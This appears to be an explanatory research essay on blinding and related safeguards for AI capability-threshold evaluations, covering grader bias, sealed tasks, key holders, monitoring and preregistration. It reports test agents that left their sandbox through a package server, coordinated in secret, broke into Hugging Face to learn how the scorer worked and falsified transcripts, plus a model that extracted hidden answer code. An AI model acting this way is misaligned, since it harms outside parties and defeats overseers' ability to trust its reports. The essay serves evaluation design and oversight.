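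Naming an answer's author made almost no difference to its score on factual questions. The largest shifts came on politically sensitive questions about computer chips, where the judge GLM 5.1 scored Sarvam M's answers 7 points higher when their author was named. Across all the political questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored GPT OSS 1.56 points higher, while Mistral Large 3 scored Sarvam M lower.

Pardasani and Singh call this a pilot, and it is weak evidence. They don't state the scale of the scores, so it is unclear how large a shift of 7 points is. They also compared 18 pairs of judge and author. On the factual questions, one pair had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a shift at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Chance would produce about one such result among 18 pairs. On the political and preference questions, two pairs had p-values below 0.05, but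 the lower one, 0.0042, would not pass a standard correction for 18 comparisons, which requires 0.0028.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful experiment that found a clearer effect. To separate the effect of a label from that of writing style, the researchers gave their judges no model-written text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the same ten models rated the selections. The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally when blind, and told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model".

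Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and those labeled as another model's averaged about 4.5. The true source made no difference, and all ten judges favored selections labeled as their own. A 0.4-point shift could decide a borderline case, but it would not turn a clear failure into a success.

Real names can have larger effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised a text's scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of the text's actual source. False labels shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the direction of the bias depended on the judge. Several models agreed most with statements that had no stated author, but OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more when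 it was told that a person or an AI had written them. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a known source by subtracting a fixed amount.

Anthropic ran the test closest to threshold evaluation. It checked whether Claude models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Haiku 4.5. That is reassuring for Anthropic's newer graders, although the test measured only the effect of the authorship label.

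No published experiment appears to have had people score the same agent transcripts with and without the model's name. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias* cites earlier findings that a source's credibility sways human readers too. But human evaluators of AI models know much more about what a verdict would mean for their employer, and nobody has measured how that affects their grading.

### Style can give the model away

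Hiding a model's name helps only if graders can't recognize the model in other ways. After Chae and colleagues removed all the writing, a simple program could still identify the model from a set of story elements 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing. An agent's transcript also contains prose, commands and working habits, so the model is probably easier to recognize.

AI graders may favor their own kind of answer without recognizing it as theirs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them, and were instructed not to guess. The bias for each answer was the average rank the seven other judges gave it minus the rank its own writer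 gave it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias was 2.

All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the test with names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell by 0.09 places.

This seems to contradict Chae and colleagues, who found that self-preference disappeared under blind conditions after they adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The results probably differ because the judges were reading different things. Ansari's judges saw full answers, and a model may prefer the kind of answer it would write itself. Ansari and colleagues call this an affinity for a model's own output rather than recognition.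 Their measure also can't show which judges were right, since the seven other judges may share a mistake and the doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers.

Neither blinding nor a better list of criteria can remove this kind of preference. When Ansari's judges ranked 100 questions without criteria, the average bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as with them. The judges also ranked an answer about 1.3 places higher if it was twice as long. If a new model writes longer transcripts than older ones, an AI grader may find them more convincing whether or not the source is hidden.

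Evaluators can at least choose an AI judge from a different family than the model they are testing. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favored answers from their own family by 1.27 places, and they recommend panels that mix families. But a judge from a different developer may still be biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study in which no judge scores its own output, cites evidence that judges also favor models that function similarly to them.

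If the graders are human, one person could list what happened in a run, such as the commands, the files opened and the final state of the target program, and another could apply the scoring rule to that list. The second person would see little of the model's style. But the first person's choice of what to list would affect the score, and a summary of a nine-hour run may omit a detail that would change it.

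Evaluators can also test whether the blinding worked. Once the graders have handed in their scores, they guess which of the 100 real transcripts came from the new model. Random guessing would get about 50 right, with a typical spread of 5, so 65 correct guesses would be a 3-sigma sign that the graders could tell the models apart. Pardasani and Singh propose a way to prove that a grader fixed a score before learning the author's name, by recording a coded version of the score on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. They acknowledge that this can't prove the grader hadn't already guessed the name.

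The best protection may be to take many of the planted transcripts from the new model itself. The model will have produced runs on the development tasks during elicitation, and the outsider can check those. If graders recognize the model and mark down its doubtful successes, they will mark down the planted ones too, and the bias will appear in their error rate. With ten runs on each of 50 development tasks, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would supply about 50 successes, though perhaps from only a few tasks. Unlike the other protections, this one does not depend on hiding the model's identity, but it does require that graders cannot tell planted runs from sealed ones.

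### When the frozen rule does not fit

A scoring rule written from older models' transcripts covers the behavior of older models. Such a rule might allow for a hint left in a file by accident, but not for a model that extracts the hidden code describing the expected answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's test. Graders can have the same problem. Zhang found that AI judges' reliability in one physical world did not carry over to another, so a grader who does well on familiar behavior may do badly on new behavior.

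Graders therefore need a third option, to report that the rule doesn't cover a transcript. A separate panel could then write a new clause from a description of the behavior, without knowing which model did it or how often. The graders would apply the clause to every transcript, including the older ones. This works well when several models show the behavior. If only the new model does, the panel will probably guess which model it is judging.

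The freeze can include a default for behavior that nobody can describe in advance. Evaluators could score the disputed runs both ways, publish both results and use the higher one for the verdict. In the example, the 4 clear successes and 2 unforeseen cases would count as 6 successes, so there would be no rule-out.

This default will cause some false alarms. A model that breaks into the scoring server has not done the task, and it may be unfair to count the run as a success. In a cyber evaluation, though, the break-in may be evidence of the ability the evaluators are looking for.

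A much stronger model creates a different problem. If no older model has solved the hardest tasks, any success on one shows graders that they are scoring the new model, and the people who wrote the scoring rules had no successful attempts to learn from. Clear successes need little judgment, because a program can check whether an exploit works. But when a model partly succeeds by an unfamiliar route, a grader who doesn't understand what it was doing may mistake a nearly complete attack for aimless activity and mark it as a failure. That error makes the model look safer, and planted transcripts from older models won't reveal it, because those models take routes the graders already know.

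Specialists could solve some of the hardest tasks in ways the rule writers haven't seen, and evaluators could mix their solutions in with the model's attempts. A person's work looks different from a model's, so graders would probably need to see both as lists of facts. After the result is revealed, specialists could also reread every failure on the hardest tasks and raise the score, but not lower it.

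## Who would hold the sealed results, and who would watch for danger?

The grading scheme depends on an outsider who knows which transcripts came from the new model, which ones are planted, and what the planted ones should score. Someone also has to withhold the sealed tasks from the elicitors before the freeze and the outcomes after it. A key holder is a person or body outside the analysis team that keeps such information.

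Dunnington didn't need anyone to hold a sealed result, because nobody knew his angle until he measured it. In an AI evaluation, every run leaves a result on a server as soon as it ends, and somebody with access could read it. The Muon g-2 collaboration had a similar problem and left the clock's true frequency with two people outside the collaboration.

The key holder needs little judgment to confirm that the evaluators have frozen their choices, release the sealed tasks, and open the results at the agreed time. But a single key holder could fall ill, or give in to a manager who wants an early look. Evaluators could instead encrypt the results and split the digital key among three people, any two of whom could open the file. Then nobody could look alone, and the file could still be opened in an emergency if one person were unreachable. Encryption is also safer than sealed envelopes, which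 researchers in clinical trials have opened early or held up to a light to read.

### Publishing a fingerprint

Outsiders may suspect that the evaluators changed their plan after seeing the score. On the day of the freeze, the evaluators can publish a hash of the plan, the kind of code Zhang used to lock the pass criteria. After the reveal, they can publish the plan itself, and anyone can check whether it has the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same hash.

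Graders can lock in their scores the same way. Pardasani and Singh propose recording a hash of each score. An AI judge combines its score with a secret random string before hashing it, and later submits both so that a program can check them against the hash. Without the random string, anybody could work out a count of successes out of 50 by hashing all 51 possible values and seeing which one matched.

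A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since a certain date. It leaves several other things unproven:

- **That the authors were blind.** A team could run the sealed tasks, look at the score, write a plan that suits it and hash that plan.
- **That there was only one plan.** A team could publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal the one that gave the result it wanted. A public register listing every hash for a given model would make this obvious.
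- **That anyone will ever see the contents.** A developer that dislikes its result can leave the hash unexplained, though outsiders would at least know that something was missing.
- **That the contents are true.** If a transcript is false when somebody hashes it, the hash will match the false version perfectly.

The first gap, which a hash can't close, matters most for blind analysis. The key holder can close it by releasing the sealed tasks only after the evaluators have published the hash.

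### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

Sealing the transcripts could also hide a disaster while it is happening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that happened during the company's own cyber tests. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they could install software through an internal package server.

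The agents found that they could use this server to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July they broke into its servers, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

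OpenAI had monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on these tests. A security alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, led it to investigate. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. One internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board. Blinding did not cause these failures, since nobody was hiding results. A blind evaluation would deliberately restrict what teams can share, so it needs a reliable way to pass warnings between them.

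The incident also shows that watching for danger is different from watching the score. Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so most already had the right answer. They attacked Hugging Face because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. An evaluator watching only the scores would have missed the attack, but a monitor could have caught it from network traffic without seeing any scores.

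Monitors also need records that the agents cannot alter. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that agents had falsified parts of the transcript by making one command look like another. The changes were small, but a monitor that relied only on transcripts could miss something important.

### Watchers who see the results

In a sealed cyber test, somebody has to see each attack as it happens. That person could easily count the successes, so it can't be anyone who will make choices about the analysis. Medical researchers solved a similar problem. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health recommended that large trials have a formal committee to review the data as they came in. Somebody had to protect the patients, but the people running a trial could not be expected to judge early results objectively.

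The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the modern version. A data monitoring committee is often the only group that sees unblinded results during a trial, while the sponsor, usually a drug company, and the investigators who treat the patients remain blinded. An independent statistician prepares the figures and takes no part in decisions about changing the trial. The committee should agree to its charter before any interim analysis, and ideally before the trial begins.

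The committee shares as little as possible with the sponsor. It discusses general matters, such as recruitment, in an open session with the sponsor, and the comparative results in a closed one. If all is well, its report can be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. If it wants a change, it should give the sponsor only the data needed to decide. The committee usually needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

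The FDA counts data as unblinded even if the two groups are labeled only A and B. The same applies to AI grading, because if every transcript from the new model is labeled "Model A", a grader who works out which model wrote one of them knows which model wrote the rest.

Trials also have code-break rules for emergencies, such as when a doctor needs to know what an unconscious patient has been taking. EMA's *ICH E6(R3) guideline*, an international standard for clinical trials, requires investigators to be able, from the first day of a trial, to unblind without undue delay if a patient's safety depends on it. They must promptly document and explain any early unblinding, whether deliberate or accidental.

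### Where an AI test differs from a drug trial

This division of roles carries over well to AI evaluation. A monitoring team could see everything during the sealed runs and tell the evaluators only whether to continue. Its charter would state in advance what counts as an emergency and who may stop the test. The people handling an emergency could see one transcript without learning the total score. Anyone who learned more than that would take no further part in scoring.

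The biggest difference from clinical trials is speed. A committee that meets every few months would be too slow to stop an agent that can break into a company over a weekend. The FDA doubts that committees are practical for short trials and suggests alternatives such as an independent monitor or a pause before each increase in dose. Both would suit an AI test. Software and people on duty could watch the runs, and the evaluators could start with the easiest sealed tasks and pause before each harder group.

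The watchers also need more power than a drug trial's monitoring committee, which only recommends whether to stop and leaves the decision to the sponsor. An AI developer may not have time to discuss a recommendation. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But an agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so for the most serious alarms the software should pause the run before people investigate.

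A pause can reveal something about the result. If the monitors announce that a model has escaped from its test environment, everybody will know it is good at hacking. There is then no point in preserving the blind, because a real break-in is better evidence of cyber ability than a score. The plan could say that any confirmed attack on an outside system prevents a rule-out, whatever the count.

Frequent smaller alarms could be a sign of a low score, because agents in the OpenAI incident seem to have caused trouble when they were stuck. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from the 198, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved. The monitors should therefore report only that they have paused the test, and restart any run that they stopped by mistake. The incident is also another reason for evaluators to check before the freeze that every sealed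 task can be solved, since impossible tasks encouraged the agents to look for workarounds.

### Who could do these jobs?

A separate team at the developer would be the easiest choice for either job because it already has access to the model and could start immediately. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Physicists have accepted a similar arrangement, since the people who set the Muon g-2 clock also worked at Fermilab. But Fermilab didn't depend on the result of the measurement, whereas an AI developer's staff may own shares in the company and report to the same manager as the evaluators. Nobody outside the company could check that an internal key holder had kept the results secret.

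An outside evaluator such as METR would be more credible but depends on the developer's goodwill. METR took no payment for investigating the July incident, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR also worried that a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting investigators, and says this influenced its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A key holder would face less of this pressure because it has far fewer judgments to make. But if METR had run the evaluation, it would need someone else to hold the key.

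A government institute has no model to sell and may be better able to protect dangerous material. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and already keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret. However, a government might want its country's developers to do well, or want an alarming result to support a new law. An institute that tests models would also have to choose between evaluating a model and holding the key to its results.

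Separating the two jobs is probably best. An outside organization with no other role in the evaluation would hold the key, because that job depends most on trust. A security team at the developer would watch the runs, because it can act fastest on the developer's own computers. That team should have the authority to stop a test without asking anyone, and an outside observer should see its alarms. As far as the published record shows, nobody has tried this arrangement for a capability threshold.

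### The whole evaluation, in order

The steps below use the earlier example of 50 development tasks, 50 sealed tasks and a success-rate threshold of 20 percent. The times are rough guesses in working days.

1. **Plan (5 days).** The evaluators write down the threshold, the stopping rule and the rules for scoring and repairs. The monitors write their charter. The key holder receives the sealed tasks and publishes a hash of the plan.
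2. **Development (20 days).** The elicitors work openly on the development tasks, while the monitors test their alarms on the same runs. The rule writers finish the scoring rule, and an outsider prepares the planted transcripts.
3. **Freeze (1 day).** The evaluators fix the model snapshot, the setup and the scoring rule. The key holder publishes a second hash and only then releases the sealed tasks.
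4. **Sealed runs (3 days).** The monitors see everything. The evaluators learn only whether each batch is valid and whether the test is continuing.
5. **Blind grading (5 days).** Two graders score each of the 160 shuffled transcripts.
6. **Review (2 days).** Reviewers who don't know the score check the invalid runs, the monitors' log and the graders' errors on the planted transcripts. As at BABAR, they decide whether the evaluators may unblind.
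7. **Reveal (1 day).** The key holder shows the result to the evaluators and the developer at the same moment. Specialists then reread the failures on the hardest tasks and may raise the score.
8. **Report (3 days).** The evaluators publish the plan behind the hashes, the score before and after any changes, and every code break.

The developer will want to remove dangerous or confidential details from the report. METR's agreement with OpenAI is a useful precedent. METR stated at the top of its report whether any redactions affected its conclusions beyond those it had noted in the text. The key holder should also have permission from the start to say that a result exists, so that a developer can't secretly withhold one it dislikes.

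### What each result would mean

If the reveal shows 4 successes and the graders have recognized all the planted ones, the evaluators can declare a rule-out. The developer may then go ahead without the extra safeguards if its other evidence agrees. But the evaluators should state in the report that they have ruled out only a success rate of 20 percent or more for this snapshot, with this setup, on tasks like these.

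Suppose instead that the reveal shows 6 successes out of 50, or 12 percent. The evaluators can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but they haven't shown that it has. They would need at least 16 successes to say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 20 percent, so any result from 6 to 15 is inconclusive. The cautious response is to treat the model as if it had reached the threshold, as Anthropic did when it wrote an extra risk report for Opus 4.6.

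The developer may ask for another attempt with fresh sealed tasks. This is reasonable, since a single set of 50 tasks often fails to clear a safe model. But a second attempt also makes it more likely that a dangerous model is cleared. If the true rate is exactly 20 percent, the chance of a false rule-out nearly doubles, to about 9 percent.

The evaluators can fix this by allowing two attempts in the plan and lowering the limit for each from 5 successes to 4. The chance of a false rule-out then falls to about 3.7 percent. A model with a true rate of 10 percent would get a rule-out about 68 percent of the time, slightly more often than with one attempt and a limit of 5. A single set of 100 tasks would raise that to 88 percent but would always use up all the tasks. With two attempts, the evaluators would save the second set whenever the first gave a rule-out.

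### Is there enough time before a release?

The whole sequence takes 40 working days, or eight weeks, half of it for development. Blinding adds about a week. If each reading takes an hour, two readings of 160 transcripts take 320 hours, or five days for eight graders. The same graders could read the 50 sealed transcripts once in less than a day. The review accounts for most of the remaining extra time. Transcripts of very long runs could take much more than an hour to read, so this estimate may be too low.

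Outside evaluators get varying amounts of time with a model before release, and developers don't always disclose how much. METR's investigation of the July incident, though done after the event, gives some idea of how long careful outside work can take. METR planned two days on OpenAI's premises but needed six, over three visits, and published its report four weeks after the first visit began. Even then, it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Six days would not be enough for the sealed runs and blind grading in the sequence above.

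An outside team with three weeks could do everything from the freeze onward if the developer had already finished the elicitation. But elicitation is the step where weak effort does most to make a model look safe, so the outsiders should at least check the stopping rule and read some development transcripts. With only one week, they could run the frozen setup on the sealed tasks and use a program to count the clear successes. They would have to count every doubtful run as a success and leave out the planted transcripts.

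Evaluators could also plan and do most of the elicitation on a snapshot of the unfinished model, then use the development tasks to check that the setup still works with the final one. Evaluators who worked inside the developer throughout training could do this best, but they might gradually come to think like its staff. The FDA recognizes a similar tension in medicine, where a very strict definition of independence can exclude the researchers who know most about a trial.

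The developer would still have to wait about three weeks after finishing the model. Developers can wait when they think the reason is good enough. In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run because of the July incident, at what it called significant cost. But if a developer announces a release date before the reveal, the reviewers will be under pressure to unblind on time, and any request for fresh tasks will look like a delay. So the plan should set the release date as a number of days after the reveal.

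## How does blinding compare with preregistration and held-out tests?

Blinding adds about a week to an evaluation and needs an outsider to hold the key. Researchers have three other well-known safeguards, some of which take less work. In preregistration, they publish a study's plan before collecting the data. With a held-out test set, they keep some of the questions from the model and its developer. In independent repetition, another team repeats the work. The four safeguards hide different things from different people, so one can't simply replace another.

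| Safeguard | What it hides | From whom | Error it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | The result | The analysts or evaluators | Choices that lean toward a wanted or expected answer |
| Preregistration | Nothing | Nobody | Unnoticed changes to the plan |
| Held-out test set | The tasks | The model and its developer | Memorized answers and tuning to the test |
| Independent repetition | Nothing, unless the second team can't see the first result | Nobody, or the second team | One team's mistakes and lucky results |

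If a developer accidentally trained a model on the answers to a cyber test, blinding would not help, because the score would be too high whether or not anyone could see it. New held-out tasks would solve that problem, but evaluators who watch the score on those tasks could still stop trying to elicit better performance when it looks comfortably low. A published, preregistered plan would reveal a late change to the scoring rule, but not any trial runs the evaluators did before writing the plan.

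### Publishing the plan first

Psychologists took up preregistration after many of their findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 project described by Vaccaro, 97 percent of the original studies reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did. One suspected cause is p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, which became famous for findings such as the claim that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often divided up and reanalyzed its data until an effect appeared, and journals retracted eighteen of its papers.

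Vaccaro's template adapts preregistration to experiments with AI models as subjects. Researchers write down the exact model version, its settings, the full text of every prompt, the rules for discarding refused or garbled answers, and the statistical test. They must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Trying fifteen prompts before choosing one is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it, because the researcher may have chosen that prompt for giving the expected answer.

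The template also allows plans with branches. For example, researchers can register in advance that if accuracy in a pilot is below 20 percent, they will give the model 500 more tokens of context. A stopping rule for elicitation could take the same form.

The economist John Horton and his colleagues doubt that preregistration has much benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because they make it so easy to search for a version that works. But low cost also weakens preregistration. Survey data don't exist until a researcher pays to collect them, whereas a researcher testing a released AI model can run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register the plan afterward. The template asks researchers to attest that they have not started, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest ones can lie.

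Vaccaro also suggests registering a whole set of analyses with a rule for combining them, such as using the worst case. This would suit METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. An evaluator could register all three of METR's scoring methods before the test and specify which one will decide the verdict.

### Locking the criteria

Zhang's results show why it matters to fix criteria early. Zhang locked the pass criteria for each invented physical world with a hash and labeled the locked version in the project's version control software, so any edit would leave a visible record.

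Three models each had five attempts at the world where force produces speed instead of acceleration. To pass, a model had to state and apply the right rules, and its rules had to be well organized and not redundant. GPT-5.5 met the content requirements all five times but failed on organization three times, so it passed twice. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three times and never failed on organization. If Zhang had dropped the organization requirement after seeing the results, GPT-5.5 would have moved from second place to first, with five passes to Claude's three. There are good arguments for and against that requirement, and locking it in advance kept the results from influencing the choice.

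Locking the criteria did not blind anyone, so people could still see results while making decisions the criteria didn't cover, such as how to settle a disagreement between judges.

### The case for blinding outside physics

Preregistration also handles surprises poorly, and real data often contain them. A psychologist may register a test that assumes a bell curve and then find that half the participants gave the lowest possible answer. If the psychologist changes the test, even sensibly, the result no longer counts as a proper test of the hypothesis. Blind analysts can make such a change freely because they can't see which way it moves the answer.

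Robert MacCoun, a psychologist and law professor, and Saul Perlmutter, who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics, made the general case for blinding in a 2015 *Nature* essay, *Hide results to seek the truth*. In a passage quoted by Inside Higher Ed, they list motives that distort inference, including the wish to support one's own theory, refute competitors, be first, or avoid publishing odd results. Even a good mentor's wish to help a student write a strong thesis can do so.

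MacCoun and Perlmutter wanted researchers in biology, psychology and the social sciences to adopt blind analysis. They saw two obstacles. Researchers have to hide the result without spoiling the features of the data that they need for the analysis, and they have little incentive to use a method that may deprive them of a desirable finding. MacCoun and Perlmutter proposed extra research grants for people who would try blinding and test it.

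In an interview with Stanford News, MacCoun said he did not want to make blinding compulsory. He expected people to trust blind results more, and thought researchers who chose not to work blind should say so. Those who did work blind could do more analysis after unblinding, but should label it "post-blind" so that readers would give it less weight. He thought the method would be particularly valuable for politicized research and for court cases, where an expert witness could apply a preferred method to blinded data. People with opposing interests will also argue over the verdict of a capability threshold evaluation.

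*Debiasing techniques in science* (2015), a post on the data-science blog mathbabe, responds to a *Nature* feature on the same subject. The post welcomes the idea of blinding but does not see how it would work in ordinary data science, where analysts look through the data first and form a story from what they find. A lot of AI testing works this way too. Someone who reads transcripts to learn what a new model does has no single result to hide. Blinding becomes useful later, when the evaluators know what they want to measure.

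Psychologists have since worked out how to hide a result while leaving most of the data open to inspection. Dutilh, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers describe one method in *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles that summarizes their paper. Suppose researchers want to know whether students' IQ predicts their mathematics scores. A data manager shuffles the mathematics scores among the students and gives the shuffled file to the analyst. The analyst can still look for outliers, examine the spread of the scores and check relationships among the other variables, but any link between IQ and mathematics in the shuffled file is due to chance.

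Shuffling would not hide the result of a threshold test. If a model succeeds on 4 of 50 tasks, moving the successes to different tasks still leaves 4 successes. Shuffling could help when evaluators compare two models, because a data manager could shuffle the models' names among the runs.

Blinding can also reduce arguments between people who expect different answers. In *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) show how to blind the data in three replication studies for which they were responsible. With blinded data, a team repeating someone else's experiment can check data quality without appearing to steer the result. Outside evaluators and AI developers could likewise decide which runs are invalid before either side knows whom the decision favors.

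### An experiment with 120 teams

MacCoun and Perlmutter wanted researchers to test blinding as they would test any other treatment. The only controlled comparison of blinding with preregistration seems to be Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023), *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*. In this project, 120 teams analyzed the same survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries to determine whether religious people report higher well-being, and whether the link depends on how normal it is to be religious in their country.

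Of the 120 teams, 61 preregistered their analysis and 59 developed theirs on an altered version of the data. Every team submitted a plan before receiving the real data and later reported whether it had departed from the plan.

Blinded teams reported fewer departures from their plans than preregistered teams, and those that did depart changed fewer things. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, the estimated chance of departing from the plan was 20 percent for blinded teams and 38 percent for preregistered ones. Ten of the eleven teams that changed their rules for excluding participants had preregistered, as had eight of the nine that changed how they measured religiosity, the independent variable. Choices like these are hard to get right without seeing any data.

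The published paper gives a Bayes factor of 71.4 for this difference, meaning the data were about 71 times as probable if blinding reduces departures as under the competing hypothesis. The blog synopsis, which covers the preprint, gives 11.4. Both are strong evidence by the usual conventions.

Sarafoglou and colleagues expected blinding to take less time than preregistration, but found strong evidence that the two took about the same amount (a Bayes factor of 13.2). They found no evidence on whether blinding felt like less effort to the teams, and only moderate evidence on whether it was less frustrating.

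This experiment supports one part of the case for blind AI evaluation, that people write better plans after handling realistic data. The development tasks in a sealed evaluation give elicitors that experience before the freeze. The experiment also suggests that blinding need not be slower than preregistration, at least for a survey. But a blind cyber evaluation needs planted transcripts, extra graders and monitors, which these teams did not have to arrange.

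The experiment can't show whether blinding makes an answer more accurate, because nobody knew the true relation between religion and well-being. The data on departures from planned analyses also came from the teams' own reports. Because both groups used a safeguard, the study can't show how much bias teams would have introduced without one. Bias had little room to matter on the first question, since all 99 teams whose results the organizers could put on a common scale found a positive relation. The teams also had no product release depending on the answer, whereas a developer's staff may care a great deal about the score.

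### Registering before the model exists

Researchers can run an AI model before registering a plan to test it. Thomas and colleagues get around this problem by having the researcher develop an experiment on current models, register it with a rule for choosing a future model, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researcher can't tune prompts to that model before registering because it doesn't exist yet.

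They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct answer was no for all of them. In the other, models looked at 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days to change what people ate, so the later day should have had fewer calories about half the time.

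The researchers wrote 11 configurations, which are combinations of prompts and settings. Some used slanted wording, such as a hint that polished writing might be a sign of AI. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if a model labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or at least 53 percent of the later days as lower in calories. Across 20 models from four companies, the outcome was as follows:

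- **Peer reviews.** There were 23 hacks, and 17 of them (74 percent) failed on the next model.
- **Food diaries.** There were 44 hacks, and 32 of them (73 percent) failed on the next model.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

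The bar for the food diaries was low, however, at 53 percent. The researchers say a result becomes statistically significant at 59 percent, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that. Of 184 valid diary results, 44 crossed the 53 percent bar, so a configuration chosen at random would miss it about 76 percent of the time. Configurations that had hacked one model missed it on the next model 73 percent of the time, which is about the same. Most of these hacks were probably lucky results, which a single fresh measurement removes. The study gives weaker evidence about a prompt that reliably misleads many models.

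The protocol did not appear to suppress real effects. When the researchers built a true difference into the diaries, the next model detected it about as often as the original model did when tested again. The main drawback is waiting for a new model, which took a median of about 10 days in their sample. They also argue that using a newer model without registering anything is not enough, because four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration, which a researcher who was free to search would have found.

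Threshold evaluators can't wait for the next model because their job is to judge the current one. But they usually know that a new model is coming, so they could register the scoring rule, the treatment of cheating and the statistical curve before it exists, when nobody can know which choices will favor it.

Thomas and colleagues want a misleading prompt to stop working on the next model, but evaluators eliciting a model's capabilities need a good prompt to keep working. A setup frozen on an old model may miss much of what the new one can do, so evaluators would have to finish elicitation with the new model on development tasks.

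### Tests that the model has not seen

Held-out tests guard against a model having memorized the answers, a problem physicists don't have. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out real particle physics analyses, such as measuring the mass of the Higgs boson. It combines a held-out test with blind analysis, citing Klein and Roodman's review as a model.

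An agent gets one public set of simulated data, access to the web and up to seven and a half hours to write an analysis program. The evaluators then freeze the program and run it offline on 10 to 40 "sealed worlds", depending on the task. These are other simulated data sets, each with its own secret values for the quantities the agent has to measure and slightly different detector behavior. An agent that simply reports the Higgs mass it remembers, 125 GeV, will be wrong in a world where the mass is 115 GeV.

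The score also penalizes overconfidence. Suppose an agent reports a value x with an uncertainty σ, the true value is t, and an analysis written by experts has an uncertainty σ(ref). The penalty in each world is

ln(σ / σ(ref)) + ½(z² − 1), where z = (x − t) / σ

The first part rewards precision, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty. If the agent is no more precise than the experts but claims half their uncertainty, it gains 0.69 from the first part. But z² averages 4 instead of 1, so it loses 1.5 from the second. The final score is exp(−2 × penalty), so the false claim cuts the agent's score to about 20 percent of the experts', before smaller corrections.

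Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average, 60 percent of the expert score, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 38 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 31 percent. Agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them. Results also varied a lot between attempts. On the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89 percent on its best attempt but averaged 49 percent, so reporting only the best attempt would have nearly doubled the result.

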